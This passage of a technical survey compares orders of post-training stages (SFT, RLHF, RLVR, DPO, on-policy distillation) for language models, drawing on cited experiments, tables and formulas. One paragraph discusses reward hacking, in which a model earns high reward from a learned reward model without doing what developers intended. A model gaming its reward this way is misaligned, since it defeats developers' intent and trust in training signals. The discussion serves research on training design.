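Developers who split SFT into rounds use other methods to preserve what the model learned earlier. In *Ruyi2 Technical Report*, Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained first on general instructions and then mostly on science, mathematics and code. They mixed a fixed share of the general examples into the second round to limit forgetting. NVIDIA's first pipeline also had two rounds of SFT, with harder questions and longer answers in the second. Yang and colleagues mixed all the SFT data into one round, so they had no task order to choose at that stage.

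NVIDIA's developers tried other orders for the first version. When they reversed RLHF and instruction following for the model in the table, they saw "much worse results", but they gave no scores. In an early study, they trained on mathematics and code before RLHF and instruction following. They abandoned that order because mathematics training started from a higher score and needed far fewer steps when it followed RLHF. Skipping instruction following before mathematics made little difference to the mathematics results. The first version's order is therefore better supported than most, but without figures or repeated runs, the size of its effect is unknown.

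### Why NVIDIA reversed its own order

Yang and colleagues moved instruction following to the front and RLHF to the middle, the order that had done badly in the first version. They write that the best order "is not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves. Instruction-following training still lowered scores on open-ended questions, but their new form of RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following. They therefore trained instruction following as much as they wanted, then used RLHF to recover the open-ended scores. *Omni-Thinker* placed writing after general questions for the same reason, because interference was mostly in one direction.

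The two versions differ in more than the order. In the first, RLHF ran for about 800 steps with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the reward model gave each answer a single score. In the second, RLHF ran for about 30 steps with such a penalty, and a much larger reward model reasoned about pairs of answers before scoring them. Forgetting grows with the length of later training, so a short RLHF stage that penalized drift could explain much of the improvement. Even in the second version, when Yang and colleagues also used RLHF on answers without a reasoning step, instruction following fell so far that later training could not fully recover it.

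They also found that some subjects could share a stage. Training on science questions, tool use and structured output together improved several scores and lowered none that they tracked. But adding other subjects to the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated tests, so they kept that stage separate.

### Restoring and merging skills with on-policy distillation

Yang and colleagues described the first NVIDIA pipeline as "remarkably resistant" to forgetting, but found that scores drifted more as they added subjects. Some reinforcement learning shortened the model's reasoning and reduced its variety, which made the model worse at mathematics. The researchers added an on-policy distillation stage after the first two reinforcement learning stages to recover what the model had lost.

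The teachers were earlier or parallel versions of the same model. For mathematics prompts, the teacher was the original SFT model, which was still the best at mathematics. For open-ended prompts, it was a copy of the SFT model that had gone through RLHF separately. For the remaining prompts, it was a version saved after instruction-following and mixed-subject training. Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps.

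On mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, about the teacher's level, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. AIME has only 30 problems, so distillation's gain is less than one problem. The effect on open-ended questions was much larger. A score on difficult prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps of distillation, compared with 80.7 after 160 steps of RLHF, though creative-writing scores ended up almost equal. However, the step counts for distillation leave out the RLHF its teacher had already gone through.

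Solar Open 2's developers took merging further. After SFT and one mixed stage of reinforcement learning, they trained twelve specialists in parallel, including agents for coding and office work, and distilled them into a single model. As with the separate adapters that Yi and colleagues tested, training the specialists independently removes the order effect, because none can overwrite another during training. Here, though, the skills have to fit into one shared set of parameters at the end. The developers say that the first two stages "follow established recipes", a clear case of custom.

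Lambert describes training specialists in parallel and then distilling them as the emerging approach, and cites MiMo-V2-Flash as another example. In his view, Cascade RL influenced NVIDIA's main Nemotron models a little, but the field has not accepted it as the state of the art.

### Does imitation have to come first?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. For example, *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trained a vision-language model to write code that handles objects in a simulator. The original model failed all 100 test cases because every attempt ended in an invalid format. It succeeded in 14 cases after SFT on 1,475 examples from a teacher model, and in 84 after further training with reinforcement learning.

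When reinforcement learning began, about 8.4% of the model's training attempts succeeded. If every prompt were equally hard, about 75% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success, which a method like GRPO could compare with the failures.

SFT also teaches the model to write answers in a form that the automatic checker can read. Chang and colleagues list this as something SFT must supply, along with broad knowledge and the ability to handle long conversations. They also kept only training questions that gave a useful signal. For their search agent, this excluded nearly half of the candidate questions, because the model solved 15.5% of them in none of eight attempts and 31.4% in all eight.

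These results support giving the model *some* ability before reinforcement learning begins, for example through SFT. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends SFT first, then partial credit for incomplete answers if every reward is still zero. Verma also notes that DeepSeek-R1 developed reasoning from rewards alone, so a base model that already succeeds sometimes may not need SFT first. Controlled experiments that swap the two stages test the effect of order better than any of these pipelines.

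Too much SFT can also interfere with later training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* used only about one pass through each dataset, to keep the model's answers varied. Chang and colleagues ran three passes but continued training from the version saved after about 1.6, because test scores had stopped improving even though the loss was still falling.

### Should preferences come before or after task rewards?

In the first NVIDIA pipeline, RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench score from 56.7 to 67.2 even though its prompts contained no code. The developers attribute the gain to shorter, less repetitive answers, which leave more room within the length limit for solving the problem. This result is the best evidence for training on preferences before training with a strong task reward, and it fits the developers' finding that mathematics training took fewer steps after RLHF.

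Chang and colleagues put RLHF last, mainly because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Unit tests for code are hard to fool, but a learned reward model is easier to fool. They argue that running RLHF last shortens the time that a gameable reward is "under optimization pressure". This argument is weak as stated, because each reward applies only during its own stage, so moving the stage does not change the number of steps that use it. Running RLHF last does mean that no later stage can build on a bad habit it creates, or correct that habit.

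The final RLHF stage raised Rufus-Air's score on difficult open-ended prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 and its creative-writing score from 38.6 to 53.0. The other scores the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. An earlier run on less carefully filtered prompts had noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, so the harm from a final stage depends heavily on its data.

Their only test of order within the pipeline started instruction-following training from either the reasoning-trained model or the SFT model. Instruction following improved more after reasoning training, particularly on the most complex instructions. But they did not train a model on instructions first and reasoning second, so the comparison measures the effect of adding reasoning training, not of its position.

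Later stages did not always preserve earlier gains. Reasoning training raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5, but the score fell to 67.9 after code training. After instruction-following training, the same saved model scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another, so differences of 2 or 3 points between stages may be measurement noise. Chang and colleagues say that earlier experiments and available computing power shaped their order, and that they have not shown it to be the best one.

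### Does the most expensive stage go last?

The developers of the first NVIDIA pipeline put software engineering last because, they said, it is the most specialised subject. Leaving it until late also lets a developer train for as long as the budget allows. Feedback for software agents takes a lot of compute because each attempt can involve hundreds of commands and a full run of a test suite.

Compute use also does not rise steadily along a pipeline. In Rufus-Air's pipeline, SFT used the most compute of the stages measured, about 13 days on 64 eight-processor machines. The coding-agent stage stopped when it reached the compute limit, and two more stages followed. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 65.6 to 67.8 during the coding-agent stage and was back at 65.6 in the finished model. The change is small for a test of 500 problems, but it illustrates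 the risk that later stages will undo the gains from a short, compute-heavy stage.

### Returning to supervised training

*Limite 1B* departs further from the usual order by returning to SFT after reinforcement learning. Its developers used a high learning rate and reused old answers to save computing time, and training eventually became unstable. Answers took a lot of compute to generate, and a lower learning rate would have made each one less useful, so the developers inserted short rounds of SFT instead.

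These rounds gave the model new information and raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct. They also made its answers less like those reinforcement learning had taught it to write. To keep some of what the model had learned from each method, the developers averaged the weights from before and after SFT, then continued reinforcement learning from the averaged model.

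## What happens when supervised training and reinforcement learning swap places?

Swapping the two stages can erase most of what either one taught. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT followed by RLVR scored 52.5 on mathematics, while RLVR followed by SFT scored 37.4, lower than either method alone. A common explanation is that one stage leaves the model too certain of its choices to learn from the next, but this fits only some experiments. Several studies that put SFT first found that extra SFT raised a model's score before RLVR but lowered its score after RLVR.

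### Both orders on the same model

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with SFT and RLVR in both orders. The SFT stage made three passes through 46,000 mathematics problems with answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The RLVR stage ran GRPO on the same problems for 500 steps, with eight answers per prompt and a reward of 1 for each correct answer, so the subject stayed the same when the order changed.

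The table gives percentages correct on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 16.5 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 21.2 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 47.3 |
| RLVR | 21.2 | 59.3 | 83.6 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| SFT → RLVR | 24.5 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 39.3 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| RLVR → SFT | 10.5 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
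| RLVR → SFT with drift penalty | 13.1 | 45.2 | 70.2 | 26.5 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than the reverse order on every benchmark, and the gap between the two orders is 15.1 points. On the AIME and AMC competition problems, RLVR followed by SFT left the model worse than it was before either stage.

The earlier RLVR seems to have made SFT less effective. RLVR → SFT ended 10 points below the 47.3 that the same SFT reached from the base model, although it started SFT from a better model. A simple recency effect cannot explain this gap, because the two scores would be close if only the last stage mattered.

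The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Fu and colleagues report 54.3 for SFT and 54.5 for SFT → RLVR on the same five benchmarks, so RLVR after SFT added 0.2 points in this comparison and 5.2 in the other. The two SFT results differ by 7 points on the same data, about half the gap between the two training orders. Still, RLVR after SFT did not lower the average score in either comparison, and 37.4 is well below both SFT scores.

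Fu and colleagues added a drift penalty to the SFT loss, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those of a reference model. They took the small improvement as a sign of "fundamental incompatibility in this ordering". This evidence is weaker than it looks because their reference was the original model, from before RLVR, so the penalty pulled the model towards a state in which it had learned nothing from RLVR. To test whether a penalty can protect the gains from RLVR, the reference would have to be the RLVR model.

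The 38.3 may not belong in this table. In the paper's other comparison, SFT with the same penalty but no RLVR scored 13.0, 45.2, 70.2, 26.5 and 36.3, almost identical to the last row. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

### Does each stage damage the other?

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves that each of the two stages worsens the other's objective when it comes second. The proof covers only these objectives, not the quality of the final model.

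For SFT followed by reinforcement learning, they assume that SFT has worked perfectly, so that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the examples do. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward r minus β times a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. This problem has a known solution:

$$p_{RL}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{SFT}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the SFT loss shows that the loss rises by

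$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\, r(x,y)\right]$$

where the inner average runs over the SFT examples. C is never negative, and it is zero only if all the example answers to a prompt earn the same reward.

Suppose the examples for one prompt contain a correct answer and a wrong one equally often, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. After SFT, each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.73 and lowers that of the wrong one to 0.27. The loss on the SFT examples rises to 0.81 because the model now gives the correct answer more often than the examples do. The formula gives the same increase of 0.12, which is the logarithm of Z (ln 1.86 = 0.62) minus the average reward of 0.5.

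The proof depends little on reinforcement learning. A model that matches its examples exactly already has the lowest possible loss on them, so any later change can only raise it.

For reinforcement learning followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that SFT moves the model by at least a certain amount, and that the reward falls in proportion to the distance moved, whatever the direction. Together these imply that SFT lowers the reward, but the second assumption already includes most of that conclusion, and that assumption can be false. In the two-answer example, the drift penalty stopped reinforcement learning from raising the probability of the correct answer above 0.73. SFT on the correct answer alone would push that probability towards 1 and raise the reward.

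The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 10,657 sentences that the model had to label as grammatical or ungrammatical. When GRPO followed SFT, the loss on the SFT test examples immediately rose and ended above that of the untrained model. When SFT followed GRPO, the reward fell sharply, and the model finished at about 67% correct, compared with about 69% before any training.

Niu and colleagues tracked the loss in one order and the reward in the other, so these measurements do not give an order gap. They also report no accuracy for SFT alone. Two passes of SFT on correct labels left the model slightly worse than it was before training, so the SFT set-up may have been poor whether or not GRPO came first. The theorems allow either order to be better, so they do not explain the lopsided result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

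### The entropy explanation

Fu and colleagues look for that explanation in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens v:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has a probability of 1, about 0.33 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if they have 0.5 each. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time.

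RLVR left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy close to zero. When SFT followed, entropy jumped and accuracy collapsed. Entropy then drifted down and levelled off after about 90 steps. When SFT started from the base model instead, entropy rose briefly, then fell steadily as accuracy improved. Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves a model but reduces its plasticity.

The curves are consistent with this account but do not establish it. A confident model's entropy will jump whenever training pushes it towards unfamiliar text, and DeepSeek-R1's long answers probably differed a lot from what the model had learned to write under RLVR, which tended to shorten its answers. SFT may have disrupted the model's existing way of solving problems before teaching it a new one. A direct test of plasticity would compare how closely the RLVR model and the base model fit the expert answers after the same SFT.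 If both fitted them equally well, the RLVR model's low score would reflect forgetting rather than a reduced ability to learn.

Low entropy also cannot be harmful in every order, since RLVR worked after SFT, which lowers entropy too. If low entropy blocks later learning, enough SFT should eventually spoil the RLVR that follows, and that prediction is easier to test.

### When more SFT is worse preparation

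Developers usually pick the SFT model with the best test score as the starting point for RLVR. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO. In one set of runs on Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RLVR.

The gap was clearest when models trained repeatedly on the same SFT data. Mistral-Nemo-12B's SFT score kept improving for four passes, but its score after RLVR stopped improving at two. Qwen3-4B's score after RLVR fell as SFT continued, even though SFT had lifted the model far above its starting level. SFT scores could also mislead about which examples to use. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores fastest, but those models gained much less from RLVR than models trained on randomly chosen examples.

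Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which eventually rises as a model starts to memorise its training data. The other is pass@k for a large k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a high pass@k gives GRPO more correct answers to reinforce than its single-attempt score indicates.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, linked the problem to entropy and plasticity. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes. The longer training barely changed the MATH-500 score (15.8, compared with 15.2 for the shorter training) but cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. During RLVR, the model trained for 32 passes had larger gradients, yet its weights moved less and its score improved less. These results measure lost plasticity more directly than an entropy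 curve does, because they show how much the model changed in response to training.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, worked out one way in which this could happen. If each of g answers is correct with probability p, the chance that a group is all correct or all wrong, and so gives GRPO no signal, is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

When GRPO uses eight answers per group, more than half the groups provide no training signal once the probability p of a correct answer falls below 0.083. Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems for different numbers of passes, then trained each version with 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows averages over three seeds on 40 test problems.

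| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RLVR | Pass@1 before RLVR | Peak pass@10 during RLVR | Pass@10 after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The model with the most SFT had the best single-attempt score (pass@1) before RLVR and the worst result after it. In one seed, its pass@1 fell to 0.02 by step 200 of GRPO. At that point, about 85% of groups would have provided no training signal.

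How much worse it did depends on the test. The peak scores come from quick tests during training with 20 attempts per problem, and the final scores come from a more thorough test with 128. The two aren't directly comparable, as the last row shows, where the final score is higher than the peak. On the thorough test, the scores are much closer together, and the best model had 1.9 passes of SFT, not 1.0.

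The formula explains only part of the decline. The most heavily trained model started RLVR with a pass@1 of 0.187. At that rate only 19% of groups carry no signal, yet the model still got worse. Groups without signal can explain why it could not recover, but not why it began to decline.

The harm from extra SFT did not appear in every model. Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35% to 41% of problems in one attempt before RLVR. All four versions improved slightly during RLVR and finished between 0.841 and 0.884. A stronger starting model may withstand more over-training before RLVR suffers.

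### Raising entropy directly

In the Qwen coding models, higher entropy was associated with better results after RLVR (rank correlation 0.69), and higher pass@1 with worse results (−0.75). Both measures change as SFT continues, so these correlations cannot show that low entropy causes the poor results. Testing that would require changing entropy while keeping everything else the same.

Aphale and Liu tried this with label smoothing, a variant of SFT that gives a small share of the target probability to every token in the vocabulary. It raised the over-trained model's entropy, but peak pass@10 during RLVR fell from 0.527 to 0.214. They argue that label smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens, whereas GRPO needs variety among plausible solutions. (The smoothed model reportedly had a pass@1 of 0.600 before RLVR. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, so either the model lost most of its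 ability within the first 50 steps or the tests differed.)

Liu and colleagues restored entropy differently, by averaging the over-trained weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions. RLVR then worked better. The averaging brought back alternatives to which the base model already assigned reasonable probability, but it also undid large changes in the weights, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy either.

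*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces PSFT, a method meant to prevent the loss of entropy. PSFT compares the probability the model gives each example token with the probability a recent copy of the model gives it. Once the model's probability is more than 1.28 times the copy's, the token stops contributing to the update, which prevents sudden jumps in confidence. The copy is refreshed during training, so the model can still change a lot over many small steps.

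They then trained both kinds of starting model with RLVR on mathematics. In the table, "other subjects" is an average over seven benchmarks, including science questions and instruction following.

| Model | First stage | Mathematics: before RLVR | Mathematics: after | Other subjects: before RLVR | Other subjects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 48.0 | 52.4 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PSFT | 47.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
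| Llama3.1-8B | SFT | 36.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | PSFT | 35.9 | 41.8 | 59.3 | 62.0 |

PSFT was about 1 point behind in mathematics before RLVR and about 1 point ahead afterwards, on both models. A developer who chose the starting model by its mathematics score would both times have picked the one that scored lower after RLVR. But the reversal is small, well within the variation between seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured in their own experiments.

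PSFT's advantage over ordinary SFT is larger outside mathematics, but most of it existed before RLVR began. Much of it comes from instruction following. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary SFT cut the IFEval score from 73.9 to 54.4, and RLVR on mathematics did not recover the loss, leaving the score at 53.9. With PSFT, the score was 73.0 before RLVR and 73.7 after.

### Distillation before or after reinforcement learning

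On-policy distillation, which combines features of SFT and RLVR, offers another check on the explanation. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The student's average score across six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark started at 18.9, and the teacher's was 42.1.

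Without SFT beforehand, the student peaked at 33.6 during distillation and then fell to 29.2 after 200 steps. A short round of SFT on the teacher's correct answers raised the peak to 35.4 and prevented most of the later decline. Going beyond about 75 steps of SFT brought little further gain. The student's entropy was 0.256 after 100 steps of SFT and 0.151 after 250, but distillation worked about equally well from either point.

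RLVR was a much stronger preparation by the usual measure, raising the student's score to 38.5, less than 4 points below the teacher's. Distillation from the same teacher then lowered it to 28.4.

The RLVR student could still learn from the teacher. Its reverse KL divergence from the teacher, which distillation tries to reduce, started at about 0.40 and fell throughout training. As the student became more like the teacher, it solved fewer problems. It ended almost exactly where a student that had skipped RLVR ended, as we would expect if only the most recent training stage mattered. In this experiment distillation overwrote the gains from RLVR, whereas in Fu and colleagues' experiment RLVR made the SFT that followed work worse than SFT from scratch.

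Students did far better when distillation came before RLVR, scoring between 38.5 and 43.1 after 260 steps of RLVR. Acikgoz and colleagues used one set of mathematics problems for whichever stage came first and another for the final stage, so the comparison is not an exact reversal. Still, distilling first scored at least 10 points higher, and it also did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In another comparison, students prepared by distillation improved more during RLVR than students prepared by SFT. Both groups began RLVR at similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. The SFT group stopped improving by about step 100 and finished between 33.4 and 36.8. Every student in the distillation group finished higher, and that group was still improving at step 260. The results for each group come from different saved versions of the student, not repeated runs with new seeds.

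Entropy did not account for the difference. The two groups overlapped in entropy when RLVR began, and some SFT students with higher entropy than the distilled ones performed worse after RLVR. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation prepares the student better because the teacher gives feedback on the student's own answers, and RLVR also trains on answers the student writes. They did not test this directly.

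Stopping distillation early also led to higher accuracy after RLVR. The best starting point was the student saved after 50 steps of distillation, when its accuracy was highest, and it reached 43.1 after RLVR. Students distilled for longer lost accuracy and reached between 38.5 and 40.8 after RLVR.

RLVR can come before distillation without harming the student's ability to learn if it is applied to the teacher instead of the student. When Acikgoz and colleagues applied RLVR to the teacher first, the teacher's score rose from 42.1 to about 57, and a student distilled from it reached 42.2 after 200 steps. With a brief SFT warm-up as well, the student reached 43.8.

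### Beyond small mathematics models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check and the final test measures what RLVR rewards. That may favour putting RLVR last. Putting SFT last could look better on a test of how well a model imitates a particular writing style. The models are also small. The largest trained in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, compared with 106 billion for Rufus-Air.

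Results are more mixed for models that take images as well as text. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, SFT on long reasoning examples helped such models with difficult questions but made their answers wordier and lowered their scores on easy questions. Reinforcement learning tended to produce shorter answers and carried over better to new problems. An average score can therefore hide opposite effects on easy and hard questions.

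Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, compared distillation with two versions of SFT as preparation for RLVR in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams. The distilled model began RLVR with five to eight times the entropy of the SFT models and a pass@16 score 2 to 5 points higher. But after RLVR, all three models reached between 53% and 54%, and their pass@16 scores were within about 1 point of each other.

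This result conflicts with the advantage Acikgoz and colleagues found for distillation, and the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why. Shen had little training data and used a benchmark on which other methods also reach about 53% to 55%, so a better starting point may have had no room to improve the result. The distilled model gained no lasting advantage even though it had much higher entropy and had trained on all the problems, while the SFT models saw only the 807 that the teacher solved.

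## Does the last preference stage decide what the model prefers?

The last preference stage usually doesn't decide what the model prefers if every stage uses DPO. In an experiment that ran two DPO stages in both orders, the final score on each objective differed by less than 4 points between orders. The method used in the last stage matters more. On survey questions, a final round of SFT replaced the preferences a model already had, DPO added to them, and GRPO sometimes could not change them.

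### Two DPO stages in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference objective and then another, in both orders. They used LoRA and one pass through at most 9,000 comparisons per objective. They did this on each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. They built objectives for verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and for instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback.

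The score is the percentage of test pairs on which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did, so 50 means no overall change. The model writes no answers during this test, so a harmlessness score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are safe.

| Dataset | Training order | First objective after stage 1 | First objective at the end | Second objective at the end |
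|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
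| UltraFeedback | Instruction following → honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness first gave higher final scores for both harmlessness (61.4 against 59.7) and helpfulness (57.8 against 55.4). This is weak evidence for that order, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 test pairs per objective, and Bhandari and colleagues ran each sequence with only one seed. Across the four datasets, six of the eight objectives had higher final scores when trained last, but the largest difference was 3.8 points, for verbosity.

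Forgetting was much larger than the order gap. On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness score fell 10.7 points when harmlessness training came second, yet it finished only 2.4 points higher when helpfulness training came last. Harmlessness training, when it came first, lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1. Helpfulness training then added 19.7 points, more than the 16.1 it added to the original model, but the final score of 57.8 was still well below the 66.1 reached with helpfulness training alone. Both orders therefore end in a compromise. In Kwapong's small image networks, by contrast, forgetting and the order gap were almost equal.

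On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness rose to 95.6 in one stage and stayed there through helpfulness training. When harmlessness training came second, helpfulness fell by 9.9 points. This is partly because the dataset has a strong harmlessness signal. The average change in preference after harmlessness training, measured on the scale of the DPO loss, was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.9 on HH-RLHF. However, this average can hide losses on individual pairs. During harmlessness training, average helpfulness on the same scale rose from 0.62 to 1.23 even though the share of pairs scoring above the original model fell, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others.

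The UltraFeedback objectives barely conflict. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty score to 84.3, and training on honesty alone raised the instruction-following score to 85.8. The second stage then improved both scores.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the change in a preference varied with how strongly the model had learned it. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the strongest learned preference lost the most, and the weakest quarter hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter gained the most. A developer who spot-checks a few well-learned preferences could therefore misjudge how much the rest changed.

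### Updates at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the losses are probably not caused mainly by the second objective pushing the parameters in the opposite direction from the first, and suggest more indirect changes in the parameters as the cause. They compared the gradients of the two objectives at several points during the second stage. The cosine similarity was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight sequences, where −1 would mean directly opposed.

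The measurement is less informative than it looks because gradients from small batches are very noisy. Two noisy vectors with 84 million entries are almost always close to perpendicular, even if the average gradients over the full datasets conflict. Similar noise may also have made Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's forecasts on new data inaccurate. Even perpendicular gradients would not rule out damage, because curvature can still raise the first objective's loss.

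Their other measurement has a bigger problem. They found that the second stage moved the LoRA matrices by only 4.5% to 16.1% of the length of the first-stage adapter, in a direction perpendicular to it. But LoRA's usual random starting values for matrices of this size have a combined length of about 48.9, and all eight first-stage adapters had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. The measurement therefore mostly compared the second-stage update with the random starting values, and the two would be perpendicular whatever the model had learned.

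Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite premise in *OrthAlign*, that preferences conflict because their updates overlap. Their method confines each new update to directions that the earlier update barely used. They add that a direction with negligible influence can become important once new training enlarges it, which is another reason not to assume that orthogonal updates protect earlier preferences.

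### How the reference model carries old preferences forward

DPO compares the model with a frozen reference, and a developer who runs a second DPO stage has to choose which model to freeze. Bhandari and colleagues froze the model at the start of each stage, so the second stage's reference had already learned the first preference. The loss therefore starts again at log 2 on every pair, however much the first stage changed the model.

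A simple case shows what this does. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a share q of the comparisons prefers A. The DPO loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each preference stage adds the log odds from its own comparisons to the preference already in the reference model. Balanced comparisons have odds of 1, and log 1 is zero, so they add nothing. The SFT loss has no reference term. It is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do, regardless of what the model did before.

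The table applies this to an initially indifferent model that learned to choose A with probability 0.80 in a first DPO stage with β = 1. Each entry is the probability of A after a second stage on the same question.

| Second stage | 50% of new data favour A | 30% favour A | 20% favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DPO, reference is the first-stage model | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
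| DPO, reference is the original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the moving reference, the new data must be as one-sided as the old data just to return the model to neutral. If the reference were the original model instead, DPO would erase the old preference as thoroughly as SFT does. The sum in the formula is the same whichever stage comes first, so in this idealised case two DPO stages with a moving reference have no order gap.

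A smaller β moves the minimum of the loss further from the reference model, but it also shrinks the gradient at the start of training. In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so both effects influence how far the model moves. This may be why experiments disagree about whether a smaller β moves the model more or less.

The reference model protects old preferences only on the questions in the new data, because the loss compares the two models only on those pairs. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both the helpfulness and the harmlessness sets, so how well the first preference survived depended on how much the two objectives shared inside the network, as in any other sequence of tasks. Bhandari and colleagues did not repeat the second stage with the original model as the reference, so the size of the effect in a full-sized model is unknown.

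### Five training paths on survey opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled how one-sided the training data were. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups gave different majority answers. The three pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They used half of the questions for training, with 25 rewordings of each.

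The experiments used 11 mixtures for each pair of groups, with the first group's answer as the target in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. In SFT, the target is the example answer. In DPO, it is the preferred answer, and the other group's answer is the rejected one. In GRPO, the rewarded answer for each prompt is chosen at random from the two groups' answers, with the probability set by the mixture.

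They compared five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT always came first because the original models could not answer in the required format. Only the last stage used an imbalanced mixture, and any earlier stages used a balanced one.

Liu and colleagues scored each model by the share of its answers that matched the first group's majority, counting only answers that matched either group's majority. If 70% of the data came from the first group and 85% of these answers matched its majority, the model had amplified the imbalance by 15 points. Average amplification over the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor completely one-sided cannot exceed 25 points. The table shows their results on reworded training questions, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the three pairs of groups.

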